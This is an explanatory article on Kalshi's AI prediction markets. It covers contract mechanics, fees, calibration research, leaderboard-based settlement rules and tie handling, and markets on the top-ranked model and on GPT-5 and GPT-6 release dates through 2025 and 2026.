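# Kalshi's AI prediction markets in 2025: top-model rankings, GPT-5's release date and words on Nvidia's earnings calls

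## How Kalshi's contracts work and how its AI trading grew

Kalshi is an American exchange where people trade event contracts. Each contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, and trades at between 1 and 99 cents. Traders and journalists usually read the price as the event's implied probability, so 57 cents means 57%. Kalshi lists contracts on inflation, the weather, elections, film awards and, since early 2025, sport, which now brings in most of its revenue. It also lists contracts on artificial intelligence. Three kinds drew traders in 2025: which company would have the top-ranked language model on a given date, when a model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 would come out, and which words executives would say on an earnings call, the quarterly conference call between a listed company and its investors.

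Most of these markets have several contracts. In a market on the top-ranked model, for example, "Google" is one contract and "OpenAI" is another. Each outcome is called a strike and has its own price, buyers and sellers.

Kalshi opened to the public in July 2021. Eight months earlier the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and other derivatives, had licensed it as a "designated contract market", the same legal category as the large futures exchanges. An exchange with this licence can list a new contract without prior approval by filing the terms with the CFTC and certifying that they comply with the law. Trading can open on the next business day. The CFTC can still object. In September 2023 it rejected Kalshi's contracts on which party would control Congress, but Kalshi sued and won in federal court in 2024. Self-certification is the normal route,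 and it lets the exchange list contracts on next month's chatbot ranking or a rumoured model while people are still arguing about them.

### One trade through the order book

Traders set the prices on Kalshi. Each strike has an order book, which lists the prices and sizes of standing offers to buy and sell it. A trader who posts a standing offer is a maker, and one who accepts it is a taker. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) describes the makers as a mixed group. A few professional firms, chiefly Susquehanna, promise to post offers to both buy and sell in return for lower fees, but Kalshi attributes only about 5% of matched bids to big institutions. The rest come from more than 2,000 smaller makers, some of them individuals.

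Suppose the highest offer to buy "Google" is 54 cents and the lowest offer to sell it is 57. The three-cent gap is the spread. A trader who wants the contract immediately takes the 57-cent offer. If Google ranks first, she receives $1 and gains 43 cents; otherwise she loses her 57 cents. The person on the other side has in effect bought "No" for 43 cents and deposits that amount. Kalshi holds both deposits, which total $1, until settlement, when it decides the outcome and pays the dollar to the winner. Neither side can lose more than it has deposited, so neither can default.

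Then there is the fee. The schedule that Kalshi filed with the CFTC in 2022 gives it in dollars as

fee = round up(0.07 × C × P × (1 − P))

where C is the number of contracts, P the price in dollars, and the rounding goes up to the next cent. For 100 contracts at 57 cents the formula gives 0.07 × 100 × 0.57 × 0.43 = 1.7157, hence $1.72. Settlement itself costs nothing. The fee per contract peaks at a price of 50 cents and shrinks towards both ends, though as a share of the stake it weighs most on cheap contracts: about 3% for our buyer at 57 cents, but 7% for someone who buys at 2 cents. Makers paid no fee until the spring of 2025. After that Kalshi charged them on some markets, at first a flat quarter of a cent per contract and then, InGame reported, from 1 July a quarter of the taker's rate.

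With the fee, 100 contracts cost our buyer $58.72, and she breaks even only if the true chance is 58.7%. Someone who doubts Google can sell to the 54-cent bidder, which means buying "No" at 46 cents plus a fee of $1.74 per hundred. That pays only if the chance of a Google win is below 52.3%. Someone who puts the chance between 52.3% and 58.7% has no reason to accept either offer. The last traded price of 57 cents therefore represents a range more than six points wide, which grows with the spread.

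*Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) reproduces a real order book that shows the same imprecision. It dates from 7 May 2025 and covers a contract on whether monthly US inflation in April would exceed 0.3%. Kalshi's page displayed 28%, the price of the last trade. Buying "Yes" cost 32 cents, with only $33.60 worth on offer at that price and another $3,336 worth at 33 cents. Buying "No" cost 72 cents, with $16.80 worth available. The displayed figure was therefore at the bottom of the spread, and a $50 order was enough to use up the best offer on either side.

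When a contract trades at 57 cents, the Yes side has put up 57% of the money in that trade. Press reports sometimes misstate this as "57% of bettors". The price doesn't show how many people are on each side, because every contract has a Yes side and a No side whatever its price, and one trader with 10,000 contracts can face 200 others with 50 each.

Traders' beliefs are harder to infer from a price. Bürgi and colleagues cite a 2006 model by the economist Charles Manski in which traders who care only about expected profit stake everything they have on whichever side looks underpriced. In that model, the average belief behind a price p can be as low as p² or as high as 2p − p². At 57 cents, this range runs from 32% to 82%. The average is lowest when the holders of 57% of the money put the chance barely above 57% and everyone else thinks the event is impossible. It is highest when the holders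 of that 57% are certain the event will happen and everyone else puts the chance just under 57%. In other models, where traders are more cautious and their beliefs are spread symmetrically around the average, the price matches the average belief. The usual reading of a price is therefore defensible, but it depends on assumptions about the traders and can be tested only against a record of outcomes.

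### Volume and liquidity

Reports on the size of these markets mostly quote volume, the number of contracts traded. Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026) follows the common practice of counting each contract at its full $1 rather than the price paid. A trader who buys 1,000 contracts at 2 cents spends $20 but adds $1,000 to the reported volume. The seller has to deposit the other $980, but loses it only if an event priced at a 2% chance happens. If the same 1,000 contracts change hands five times, the reported volume rises by $5,000.

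A parlay on Kalshi is a single bet that several things will all happen. In *Kalshi Fee Revenue In 2025 Was $263.5 Million*, O'Boyle (2026) counted $947.8 million of parlay volume in 2025 but only $3.7 million in fees. Most parlays are long shots, on which the customer pays a few cents and an institutional market maker supplies the rest of the $1 payout.

Liquidity is how much a trader can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. A market can have high volume over a month and still have a nearly empty order book on a given afternoon. Open interest is the number of contracts that traders still hold before settlement. Dune and Keyrock's *Prediction markets* (2025) reports more than $13 billion of volume in November 2025 on the exchanges it covers, against open interest of roughly $500 million. The Defiant (2025) reported that politics, elections and economics together had 2.5 times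 the open interest of sport on Kalshi, although sport had most of the volume. Election contracts can stay open for months, so they count towards open interest for much longer than bets on a football game, which are over in hours.

The typical Kalshi contract is small. Bürgi and colleagues found that the median contract attracted $8,982, counting the money on both sides, even after they dropped contracts with less than $1,000 of trading. The busiest tenth averaged $526,245. The median transaction was $35. A researcher who quotes an AI price as a forecast ought to know whether the contract was in the busiest tenth.

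### The growth of AI trading in 2025

Kalshi already had AI contracts in 2024, but elections dominated the exchange that year. Politics made up 90% of its volume in October and November, according to Pew Research Center. AI trading became news in August 2025, the month OpenAI released GPT-5. On 19 August, the Indian newspaper Mint reprinted a Wall Street Journal story, *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025), which put that month's trading in AI markets at around $20 million across Kalshi, its crypto-based rival Polymarket and other sites.

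According to PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football*, the Journal also reported that Kalshi's AI trading volume had grown to ten times its level at the start of the year. The dollar value of Kalshi's AI trading in January or August can't be calculated from the Journal's two figures, because the first is a dollar total for all platforms and the second gives only Kalshi's growth.

A small group of traders could have produced the $20 million in monthly volume. Raab describes Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader who had traded $3.2 million on Kalshi since January for a profit of $170,000. If all of that had been in AI contracts, about fifty people trading at his pace would have reached the monthly total.

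Kalshi as a whole was also growing very fast during the tenfold rise in AI trading. Fortune (2026) gives revenue estimates of $24 million for 2024 and $260 million for 2025, an elevenfold increase. SGI Europe found that Kalshi's total volume was $68 million in the week of the February 2025 Super Bowl and $1.98 billion in the last week of the year. Much of that increase came with the American football season in September, after the Journal's count, so AI trading may well have grown faster than the exchange until August and more slowly afterwards.

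O'Boyle puts Kalshi's full-year volume at $22.88 billion and its fees from takers at $263.5 million, of which sport produced 89%. The remaining $29 million or so in fees came mostly from elections and Federal Reserve decisions; he does not list technology separately. For the week from 29 December to 4 January, Cross (2026), in *Prediction Markets Record All-Time High $5.3B Volume to End 2025*, lists $6.3 million for Kalshi's "Science & Technology" category, or 0.3% of the total, and $13.6 million, or 0.7%, for "Mentions", the markets on whether someone will say a given word. Sport had 92.5%. Both small categories cover more than AI, since "Science & Technology" includes the rest of science and "Mentions" includes politicians' speeches. Polymarket's technology category was larger that week, at $9.5 million.

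According to a widely circulated figure, reported by Hajian and Armani in *Prediction Markets*, "Tech & Science" volume on Kalshi and Polymarket together rose 1,637% in 2025, to $123 million. DeFi Rate's *New Report* describes the $123 million as monthly volume, which fits the other numbers better than an annual total would. The same source gives $1.2 billion for politics. The two exchanges traded about $300 million of political contracts in the last week of December, a pace of nearly $1.3 billion a month and far more a year. If $123 million is also a month's trading, technology and science volume started at about $7 million a month. The growth was strong but from a very low base, and the figure covers all of science and technology on both exchanges.

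### How well Kalshi's prices have matched outcomes

A 57-cent price can be read as a 57% chance only if Kalshi's prices are well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 57 cents happen about 57% of the time. Several researchers have tested this using Kalshi's trading records.

Bürgi and colleagues took 46,282 contracts from the exchange's opening to April 2025, each open for at least a day. They recorded the last price before closing and the price at 24-hour intervals up to ten days earlier, which gave 313,972 prices once they counted both the Yes and the No side. Broadly, the higher the price, the more often the event happened, and the average error shrank as closing approached. But they also found a clear favourite-longshot bias: unlikely outcomes cost too much and likely ones too little. Their regression of profit on price comes to

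average profit in cents = −1.74 + 0.034 × price in cents

for a Yes contract before fees. Around 51 cents the two terms cancel, and at 57 cents the expected gain is a negligible fifth of a cent. At 10 cents the buyer loses 1.4 cents on average, which means that such contracts paid out less than 9% of the time.

A pricing error of a cent or two barely affects a forecast but can take a large share of a trader's stake. Buyers of a 5-cent contract that wins 3% of the time lose 40% of their money on average, while buyers of a 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time earn about 3%. Buyers of contracts at 10 cents or less lost over 60%. Takers had an average return of −31.46% after fees, against −9.64% for makers, who hold out for a better price and accept the risk that nobody will trade with them. These averages weight every contract equally, whatever its price, so the cheap contracts that lose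 pull them down. In dollars, one side's losses before fees equal the other side's gains. The three economists reproduced the whole pattern in a model with only modest disagreement among traders and a slight tendency to overrate small chances.

The bias appeared in all five groups of contracts sorted by trading volume. It was strongest in the group with the lowest volume and differed little among the other four. It looked weaker in the first months of 2025 than in 2024. By subject, it was strongest in crypto and a residual group called "Other", and weaker in politics and entertainment. The seven subject groups do not include technology, AI or mention markets. Some of these contracts may be in "Other", but the results do not report them separately.

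Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, had a much larger sample, 64.7 million Kalshi trades up to the end of 2025, and asked how calibration changes with the subject, the time left to settlement and the size of the trade. The method fits the equation

logit(true chance) = a + b × logit(price), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

to each group of trades. If a is 0 and b is 1, prices match frequencies. If b is above 1, prices sit too close to 50 cents, so favourites are too cheap and longshots too dear.

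Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, the slope b rises from 0.99 in the last hour to 1.32 when settlement is more than a month away. With a at zero, a slope of 1.32 means that a contract priced at 57 cents has a 59% chance of paying out and one priced at 90 cents has a 95% chance. The distortion matters more to a bettor at confident prices, since the other side of the 90-cent contract sells for 10 cents but is worth only about 5. It is especially large in politics, where a price of 70 cents a week before settlement corresponds to a chance of about 83%. In weather markets within two days of settlement, prices are instead too extreme. In politics, the slope was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than a hundred, so prices were less accurate in large trades. Trade size made little difference in the other subjects.

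Le's six subjects are sport, politics, crypto, finance, weather and entertainment, so the study has no result for AI either. Applying the result for a similar subject to AI would be risky. The model performed poorly when Le left out one subject and tried to predict its calibration from the other five, and roughly half of the raw variation in the slopes was estimation noise. Calibration can also change within a contract's last hour. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, examined 23 million Kalshi trades on American basketball, baseball and hockey and found good calibration in the middle of a contract's life but large errors in its final ten minutes. In those minutes, hockey contracts priced at 10 to 40 cents almost never paid out.

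Industry reports tend to summarize accuracy in a single number. Hajian and Armani, for example, cite a Brier score near 0.09 and call prediction markets "the most accurate forecasting systems we have". The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The score depends heavily on how hard the questions are. A perfectly calibrated 5-cent contract scores 0.0475 on average and a perfectly calibrated 50-cent contract 0.25, and about two-thirds of the prices that Bürgi and colleagues collected were 10 cents or less or 90 cents or more. Le, who uses prices between 5 and 95 cents, finds that politics has the best score of six categories (0.119, against 0.185 for sport) but the worst calibration. A low score for a whole exchange is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of a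 contested AI contract priced at 57 cents.

The closest evidence to a test on AI contracts comes from Bartlett and O'Hara, who divided 41.6 million trades by who could know the answer in advance. Their "single-name" markets depend on one company or person, so a few insiders may know the deciding fact, while "broad-based" markets concern things like inflation or the S&P 500 share index. Yes prices exceeded the actual frequency of Yes outcomes by 0.2 percentage points in broad-based markets and 4.5 points in single-name markets. The single-name excess appeared at middling prices as well as low ones, unlike the favourite-longshot bias. Takers bought Yes in 60% of single-name trades, but only 31% of those markets settled Yes. Makers earned 1.91 cents per contract in single-name markets, more than twice the 0.82 cents in broad-based ones, even though some of the traders they dealt with knew more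 than they did.

The 15,516 single-name markets include 2,635 on words in earnings calls and 41 on the governance of OpenAI. Bartlett and O'Hara pool both groups with markets on Spotify charts, Super Bowl guests and Donald Trump's speeches, and don't report calibration separately for either. If the 4.5-point gap held for an AI contract of this type, a Yes price of 57 cents would imply a chance of about 52 or 53%.

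## Markets on which company has the top-ranked model

Kalshi settles bets on who has the best AI using the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Arena began as LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a project of researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and later took the name LMArena. Visitors to the site type a prompt, read anonymous answers from two different models and vote for the better one. Contrary Research reported that the site had collected more than 3.5 million votes on over 400 models by September 2025.

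### From votes to a rank

Arena doesn't rank models by the share of votes they win, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would come out too high. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, it uses a Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates the strength of all the models together from the record of who beat whom. The result is the Arena Score. The gap between two scores gives the expected win rate:

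chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A) / 400))

If one model leads another by 100 points, voters should prefer its answer 64% of the time. With a 10-point lead, the figure is 51.4%, and a user comparing the two models would hardly notice the difference.

Each score also has a margin of error. As a rough guide, a model with 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents has a margin of about 12 points either way, and halving that margin takes four times as many votes. Leads at the top of the table are often smaller than 12 points, so Arena published a rank called Rank (UB), for "upper bound". A model's Rank (UB) is one plus the number of models whose ranges lie entirely above its own, so several models can share first place.

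Arena can also adjust the scores for style. Voters tend to like long answers with headings, bullet points and bold type. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which estimates how models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting. This was partly a response to users who wondered why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low, and it changed the models' order. Kalshi's year-end 2025 market used the ranking without style control, so a model could gain from its formatting.

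### One tie under three rules

Suppose a Google model scores 1470 on settlement day, an OpenAI model 1460 and an Anthropic model 1440, each with a margin of 6 points. Google's range is 1464 to 1476 and OpenAI's is 1454 to 1466. These ranges overlap, so both models have a Rank (UB) of 1. Anthropic's range ends at 1446, below the other two, so its model is third.

Kalshi's *TOPAI* rules cover markets on whether a company will have the top-ranked model at any time before a deadline. Kalshi checks the leaderboard each day at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and a tie doesn't count. In our example, neither Google nor OpenAI wins that day, but the market stays open. If Google's lead grows from 10 points to 13 the next morning and the margins stay the same, the ranges no longer overlap and Google's contract pays $1. The larger lead raises Google's expected win rate against OpenAI from 51.4% to 51.9%.

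Under Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* rules, each strike is a named model and the market settles on a single date. Kalshi breaks a tie on Rank (UB) by Arena Score, then by number of votes, then by release date, with the earlier model winning. Google's model wins here because its Arena Score is 1470 and the other model's is 1460, even though the leaderboard treats that difference as too small to rank one above the other.

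The third set of rules applied to the year-end market, which the brokerage app Robinhood offered to its customers. Under the terms on Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* page, every strike settles as No if two models tie under Rank (UB). If Google and OpenAI tied, for example, people who bought Yes on either company would lose, and people who held No on either would be paid.

A tie between two models from the same company is treated differently from a tie between companies. *Which AI will be the best at the end of 2025?*, a play-money version of the market, quotes a clarification that Kalshi issued in March 2024, when two versions of GPT-4 shared first place with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. OpenAI's strike would have settled Yes if only the two GPT-4 versions had tied, but with Claude also in the tie, both companies' strikes would have settled No.

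### The year-end 2025 market

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. By 19 August, according to blocmates' *59% of Kalshi Traders Bet Gemini Will Outshine ChatGPT and Grok* (2025), the price of Gemini, Google's family of models, had risen to 59 cents from nearly 50 earlier in the week. ChatGPT had dropped from about 25 cents to 19, and xAI's Grok from about 19 to 13. Total trading volume was $7.4 million. Prices were similar on 28 August, when PYMNTS reported 58 cents for Gemini, 19 for ChatGPT, 17 for Grok and 2 each for Claude and Meta's Llama. Volume had reached $8.1 million. On Polymarket, Google was at 66%.

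Kalshi's five August prices add up to 98 cents, which left very little for a tie. Someone who bought No on all five would have paid $4.02 plus about 4 cents in fees, if the displayed prices were available, and received $4 if one of the five won or $5 if none did. The purchase made sense for anyone who thought a tie, or a win by some other company, was more than 6% likely. That threshold seems low, since three models had shared first place in March 2024 and PYMNTS quotes a Kalshi user who had noticed a tie that very month.

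The model that eventually won had not been released in August. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the winner of Kalshi's monthly market in October and Gemini 3 Pro as the winner in November. A price of 58 cents in August was therefore partly a forecast of release dates. One commenter on the play-money market had argued that Google and OpenAI were so close that whichever released a model nearest to 31 December would win.

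Late in the year, Gemini traded at 88 cents on Robinhood, ChatGPT at 9 cents and Grok at 5 cents. A later Robinhood page listed Gemini at 98 cents and every other company at 1 cent.

Google finished the year in first place. DeFi Rate's results for December 2025 list Gemini 3 Pro as the winner on Kalshi and Google as the winner on Polymarket. These results don't quite prove that the year-end contract paid out, because Kalshi's monthly market breaks ties and the year-end market did not. But traders would not have priced Gemini at 98 cents if they had expected a tie, so it almost certainly settled Yes.

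On that basis, the Gemini contract's August price of 58 cents has a Brier score of (1 − 0.58)² = 0.176, against 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The squared errors for all five strikes are 0.1764, 0.0361, 0.0289, 0.0004 and 0.0004, an average of 0.048. Giving each company an equal 20% would have averaged 0.16. Polymarket's 66% for Google scores 0.116, better than Kalshi's 58%. Because Google won, any higher forecast would have scored better still, and 100% would have earned a perfect score of 0 even if such certainty was unjustified in August.

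One result can't show whether the August prices were well calibrated, because calibration is measured by how often events happen across many markets. If Google's true chance in August was 90%, its win was about one and a half times as likely as it would have been at 58%, so the win is only weak evidence about which number was right. Distinguishing a true rate of 58% from one of 68% with reasonable confidence would take about a hundred independent markets priced at 58%. The other four strikes don't add independent evidence, because Google's win settled them too.

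### Foster McCoy's trade on Gemini

The best-known trade in these markets came in the hours after GPT-5's release. Day trader Foster McCoy saw that people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favour GPT-5. Raab reports that McCoy put $4,500 on Gemini in the market "Best AI This Month", made $10,000 within a few hours and sold as other traders came to agree with him.

If the whole gain came from that stake, the $4,500 became about $14,500 and the price more than tripled. Kalshi contracts trade at no more than 99 cents, so he would have paid at most about 31 cents on average. Polymarket's price for Google moved by a similar amount, from about 25% to about 80% on GPT-5's release, according to commenters on the forum Hacker News discussing the article *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5*. At those prices, $4,500 would buy 18,000 contracts that could then be sold for $14,400.

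Raab doesn't say what the other traders had misread, but it may have been style control. After the launch, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, reported that GPT-5 had taken first place on LMArena in all categories, and AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5* also put it at the top of the text leaderboard. But Polymarket used the version of the leaderboard without style control for settlement, and the Hacker News commenters found Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead on that version by 1471 to 1462. The article's author had taken Google's rising price as a sign that traders expected Gemini 3 in August. He at first insisted that GPT-5 also led without style control, then corrected the article.

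Some evidence suggests that the leaderboard's default view was the wrong one to check for these contracts. Robinhood's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?* tells traders to switch on "Remove Style Control" when they check the result. Polymarket's rules for a December 2025 market, reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, describe style control as the default setting. A trader who checked only the default view in August could easily have bought the wrong company. But none of these sources connects the default view to McCoy's trade, and the people he bet against may have made some other mistake.

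Whatever the cause, McCoy profited from knowing how the contract would settle and didn't need to judge whether GPT-5 was the better model. Google's price could also be high without a large lead. A nine-point gap means that voters prefer Gemini's answer 51.3% of the time, but a contract on Gemini can reasonably trade at 80 cents if the gap is likely to last until the end of the month. The Kalshi user quoted by PYMNTS missed this when he wondered why prices were so far apart in "a tight race".

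The trade also took little money. DeFi Rate puts the volume of Kalshi's August market on the top model at $291,456 for the month. If McCoy used that market, buying and selling 18,000 contracts would have made up about an eighth of that volume.

### Rank and capability

Kalshi has described the leaderboard as a measure of how capable models are. Its *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification* (2024) covers a contract on the gap in Arena Score between OpenAI's best model and Google's, and the product's official name refers to that gap as a "difference in capability". Jack Such, a Kalshi spokesman, told PYMNTS that the exchange's markets were "a source of truth" on subjects including AI progress. Both statements assume that the top-ranked model is the most capable.

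Singh and colleagues give reasons to doubt Arena's rankings. Several of them work at Cohere, an AI company whose models Arena ranks. Using records of 2 million votes on 243 models, they found that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions before its Llama 4 release in 2025, and Google tested 10 in the first three months of that year.

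Testing many versions raises the published score in two ways. Some versions are better than others, and picking the best is ordinary product development. Scores also vary by chance, depending on which voters each version gets. If a company submits ten equally good versions, the highest of their scores will on average overstate the model's strength. To show the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

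The paper also simulates the gain, but its numbers are hard to use. One passage gives the advantage as about 100 points from 10 versions, and another gives it as about 50 points from 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's side, objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose. It adds that the simulation mixes real differences in quality with luck.

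LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any company may test as many versions as Arena has room for. LMArena points out that the identical copies' margins of error overlap, so their scores are consistent with equal strength. It estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, a gain that shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. LMArena also promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived if the company had tested more than ten versions at once.

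Arena's argument about the simulation is the stronger one. But its own estimate of 11 points is more than the nine-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in August, so a lucky pick could still put the wrong company in first place for a while. The year-end market's strict tie rule gave some protection against this, since a lead that small often counts as a tie. The *TOPMODEL* rules give none because they break ties by score.

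The reply also does not address companies that build a version specially for the leaderboard, of which Meta's Llama 4 is the clearest case. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version it entered was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison was disappointed by Arena's first response to the paper. He thought that letting companies enter dozens of models and publish only the best score encourages them to game the leaderboard.

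Companies can also train on what Arena's users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of all the site's data. In their experiment, a model trained with a large share of Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on the ArenaHard test, up from 23.5% without it. LMArena replies that this result does not carry over to human votes, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge. The researchers cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings, but that was measured across existing models and doesn't show that training on the data would produce the same gain on Arena.

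A model 100 points behind the leader on the leaderboard is still very probably worse at what Arena's visitors ask for. But the contracts usually depend on the order of the top two or three models, whose scores are close enough for luck, formatting or special preparation to decide it. Traders can take these factors into account, so a price can be an excellent forecast of the ranking but weak evidence of which model is more capable.

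Kalshi has also listed a contract based on test scores instead of voters' preferences. Under its *CODINGMODEL* rules, the contract pays out on the company with the highest coding average on LiveBench, a set of questions with objectively checkable answers. Companies that tie for first split the dollar, so Yes on each pays 50 cents in a two-way tie. The contract covers only coding, but a model can't raise its score by writing longer or prettier answers.

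### The monthly markets in 2026

Kalshi's monthly markets in 2026 had named models as strikes, while Polymarket's had companies. DeFi Rate's figures for January to October show how much that mattered:

| Month (2026) | Kalshi result | Kalshi volume | Polymarket winner | Polymarket volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Gemini 3 Pro | $1.54 million | Google | $28.97 million |
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | $3.23 million | Anthropic | $22.46 million |
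| March | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | $0.56 million | Anthropic | $16.22 million |
| April | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | $1.41 million | Anthropic | $21.09 million |
| May | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | $0.90 million | Anthropic | $11.88 million |
| June | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | $0.06 million | Anthropic | $22.32 million |
| July | All strikes No | $1.69 million | Anthropic | $8.23 million |
| August | Claude Opus 5 Max | $0.16 million | Anthropic | $3.27 million |
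| September | All strikes No | $0.25 million | Anthropic | $4.24 million |
| October | All strikes No | $0.10 million | Google | $4.24 million |

In three of the ten months, every Kalshi strike settled No because Kalshi had not listed the model in first place. In July, Anthropic had the top model, but someone who bet on Anthropic through Kalshi still lost. Because an unlisted model can finish first, adding up the prices of the listed Claude models does not give Anthropic's chance of winning.

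Anthropic's eight-month run also shows that a year-end price is of little use for predicting the following months. Late in 2025, Robinhood's page on companies with a sole number one model listed Anthropic at 1 cent. That was a fair price for a contract about to expire, but Anthropic was in first place by the end of February.

Kalshi's ten markets drew about $9.9 million in trading volume, not much more than its single year-end market had reached by August 2025. Polymarket's drew about $143 million, roughly fourteen times as much, although the two exchanges may not count volume in the same way. Trading on both was far lower in the autumn than at the start of the year. On 24 November, Google's Gemini 4 models held the top three places on the text leaderboard, with scores of 1539, 1528 and 1523. Google's odds on Polymarket were 97%, and the two exchanges' November markets had drawn about $1.95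 million combined.

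## Markets on when GPT-5 and other models would be released

Kalshi also lists contracts on release dates, such as whether OpenAI will release GPT-6 before 1 October. Under *MODELRELEASE*, Kalshi's general rules for these contracts, the company must release the model to the public after trading opens and before the stated date. A closed beta (a trial for invited users) doesn't count, but a release to only some paying subscribers does. Kalshi settles the contract using information from the AI company itself, the "Source Agency".

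### From deadlines to dates

A release market usually has several deadlines, each with its own contract. If a model comes out on 10 September, the "before 16 September" contract pays, and so does every later one. Prices should therefore rise with the date, and their sum can be far more than $1. The implied chance of a release between two deadlines is the price for the later deadline minus the price for the earlier one.

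Hari (2026), in *GPT-6 Release Date Odds*, recorded Kalshi's order book for GPT-6 on the afternoon of 2 September 2026. The midpoints between the best offers to buy and sell give these chances:

| Release of GPT-6 | Calculation (cents) | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before 16 September | 86.5 | 86.5% |
| 16 to 30 September | 88 − 86.5 | 1.5% |
| October | 93 − 88 | 5% |
| November or December | 92.5 − 93 | −0.5% |
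| Not before 2027 | 100 − 92.5 | 7.5% |

The −0.5% can't be a real probability. It appears because few people were trading the last strike, and an error of a cent in either price is enough to produce it. Small differences are unreliable for the same reason. To bet on a release from 16 to 30 September, a trader would buy "before 1 October" at 89 cents and sell "before 16 September" at 84. That costs a net 5 cents, or about 6.6 with fees, for a window with a 1.5% chance, calculated from the midpoints.

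Prices also move when a deadline passes without a release, even if no one has heard of a delay. In an invented example, "by 31 July" trades at 30 cents and "by 31 August" at 65, which implies a 35% chance of an August release. If July ends with no release and no other news, the August contract should fall from 65 cents to 50, because 35 / (100 − 30) = 0.5.

### The GPT-5 market

Kalshi had a GPT-5 contract in 2024, but no history of its GPT-5 prices before the 2025 launch has turned up. Launch-week coverage quoted Polymarket, so the prices and volumes here are Polymarket's. It listed a separate contract for each deadline. Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, gives these totals:

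| Deadline in 2025 | Volume | Traders | Released in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June | $435,000 | 673 | No |
| 31 July | $2 million | 2,508 | No |
| 5 August | $872,000 | 880 | No |
| 10 August | $3 million | 1,481 | Yes |
| 15 August | $1 million | 1,104 | Yes |
| 31 August | $1 million | 1,260 | Yes |

The six contracts drew about $8.3 million. Every trade has someone on each side, so the large volume on the missed July deadline doesn't mean that traders expected a July release. Polymarket also sold contracts on single days, whose prices give the odds for a date without any subtraction, but they were smaller. The one for 8 August drew $130,000 by Struct's count.

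OpenAI released GPT-5 on Thursday 7 August. Earlier that week, Polymarket's odds of a release by Sunday 10 August were 75%, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*. The 5 August contract traded at about 0.1 cents just before it expired. If the 10 August contract was still at 75 cents then, nearly all of that 75% was for a release between 6 and 10 August.

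This was a good forecast, with a Brier score of 0.06, but it came very late. Digital Money Box attributes the rise to OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's appearance on Theo Von's podcast, his posts on X and press leaks. The traders were therefore at least partly following OpenAI's hints. Showing that prices were ahead of the company would require a rise before those hints, and the 75% figure is not evidence of one. *Will GPT-5 let OpenAI break away from the pack?* (Goldman, 2025) noted on launch day that many people in the industry had expected GPT-5 sooner.

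Hari's record of Kalshi bids on Astra, a later OpenAI model, shows that the highest bid for "Astra before 18 September" was 73 cents on the night of 31 August 2026. The next day, OpenAI wrote that it planned to make the model "available soon". The bid rose to 82 cents by that evening and 93 by the following morning. Traders therefore already thought a release by the deadline was likely before OpenAI made its clearest statement, though the company had been discussing Astra in public for a month and had called it "our upcoming model" on 28 August.

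### Names and wording

Kalshi defined GPT-4.5 loosely in its contract on the model's release. Its *CFTC Regulation 40.2(a) Notification Regarding the Initial Listing* (2024) covers any model named GPT-4.5 and any that followed GPT-4 much as GPT-3.5 had followed GPT-3, but not GPT-5. A beta version would count, although it would not under the *MODELRELEASE* rules.

In its market *GPT-4.5 released in Q2 2024?*, Kalshi decided that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released on 13 May 2024, counted as GPT-4.5. Kalshi explained on the market's page that OpenAI had presented GPT-4o as its new flagship and as a separate class of model, as it had with GPT-3.5. Kalshi also said that GPT-4o had its own training data and was more than another "Turbo" version of GPT-4. These arguments are reasonable, but people who bought No because they expected OpenAI not to use the name GPT-4.5 that quarter lost, even though OpenAI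 didn't release a model with that name until February 2025. The disputed market had only $19,128 in volume.

Kalshi's 2024 contract on GPT-5 depended on whether OpenAI would have "revealed" the model by the end of the year. Its terms, which appear in the Manifold play-money market *Is there a Kalshi/Polymarket arbitrage regarding the GPT-5 release?*, required OpenAI to announce that it had created a model named GPT-5. Even a "GPT-4.9999" would not count. Polymarket's 2025 contracts required a release, meaning that the public could use the model, if only through an open beta or a waitlist that anyone could join. A model with another name also counted if people recognised it as a successor to GPT-4 and a step comparable to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

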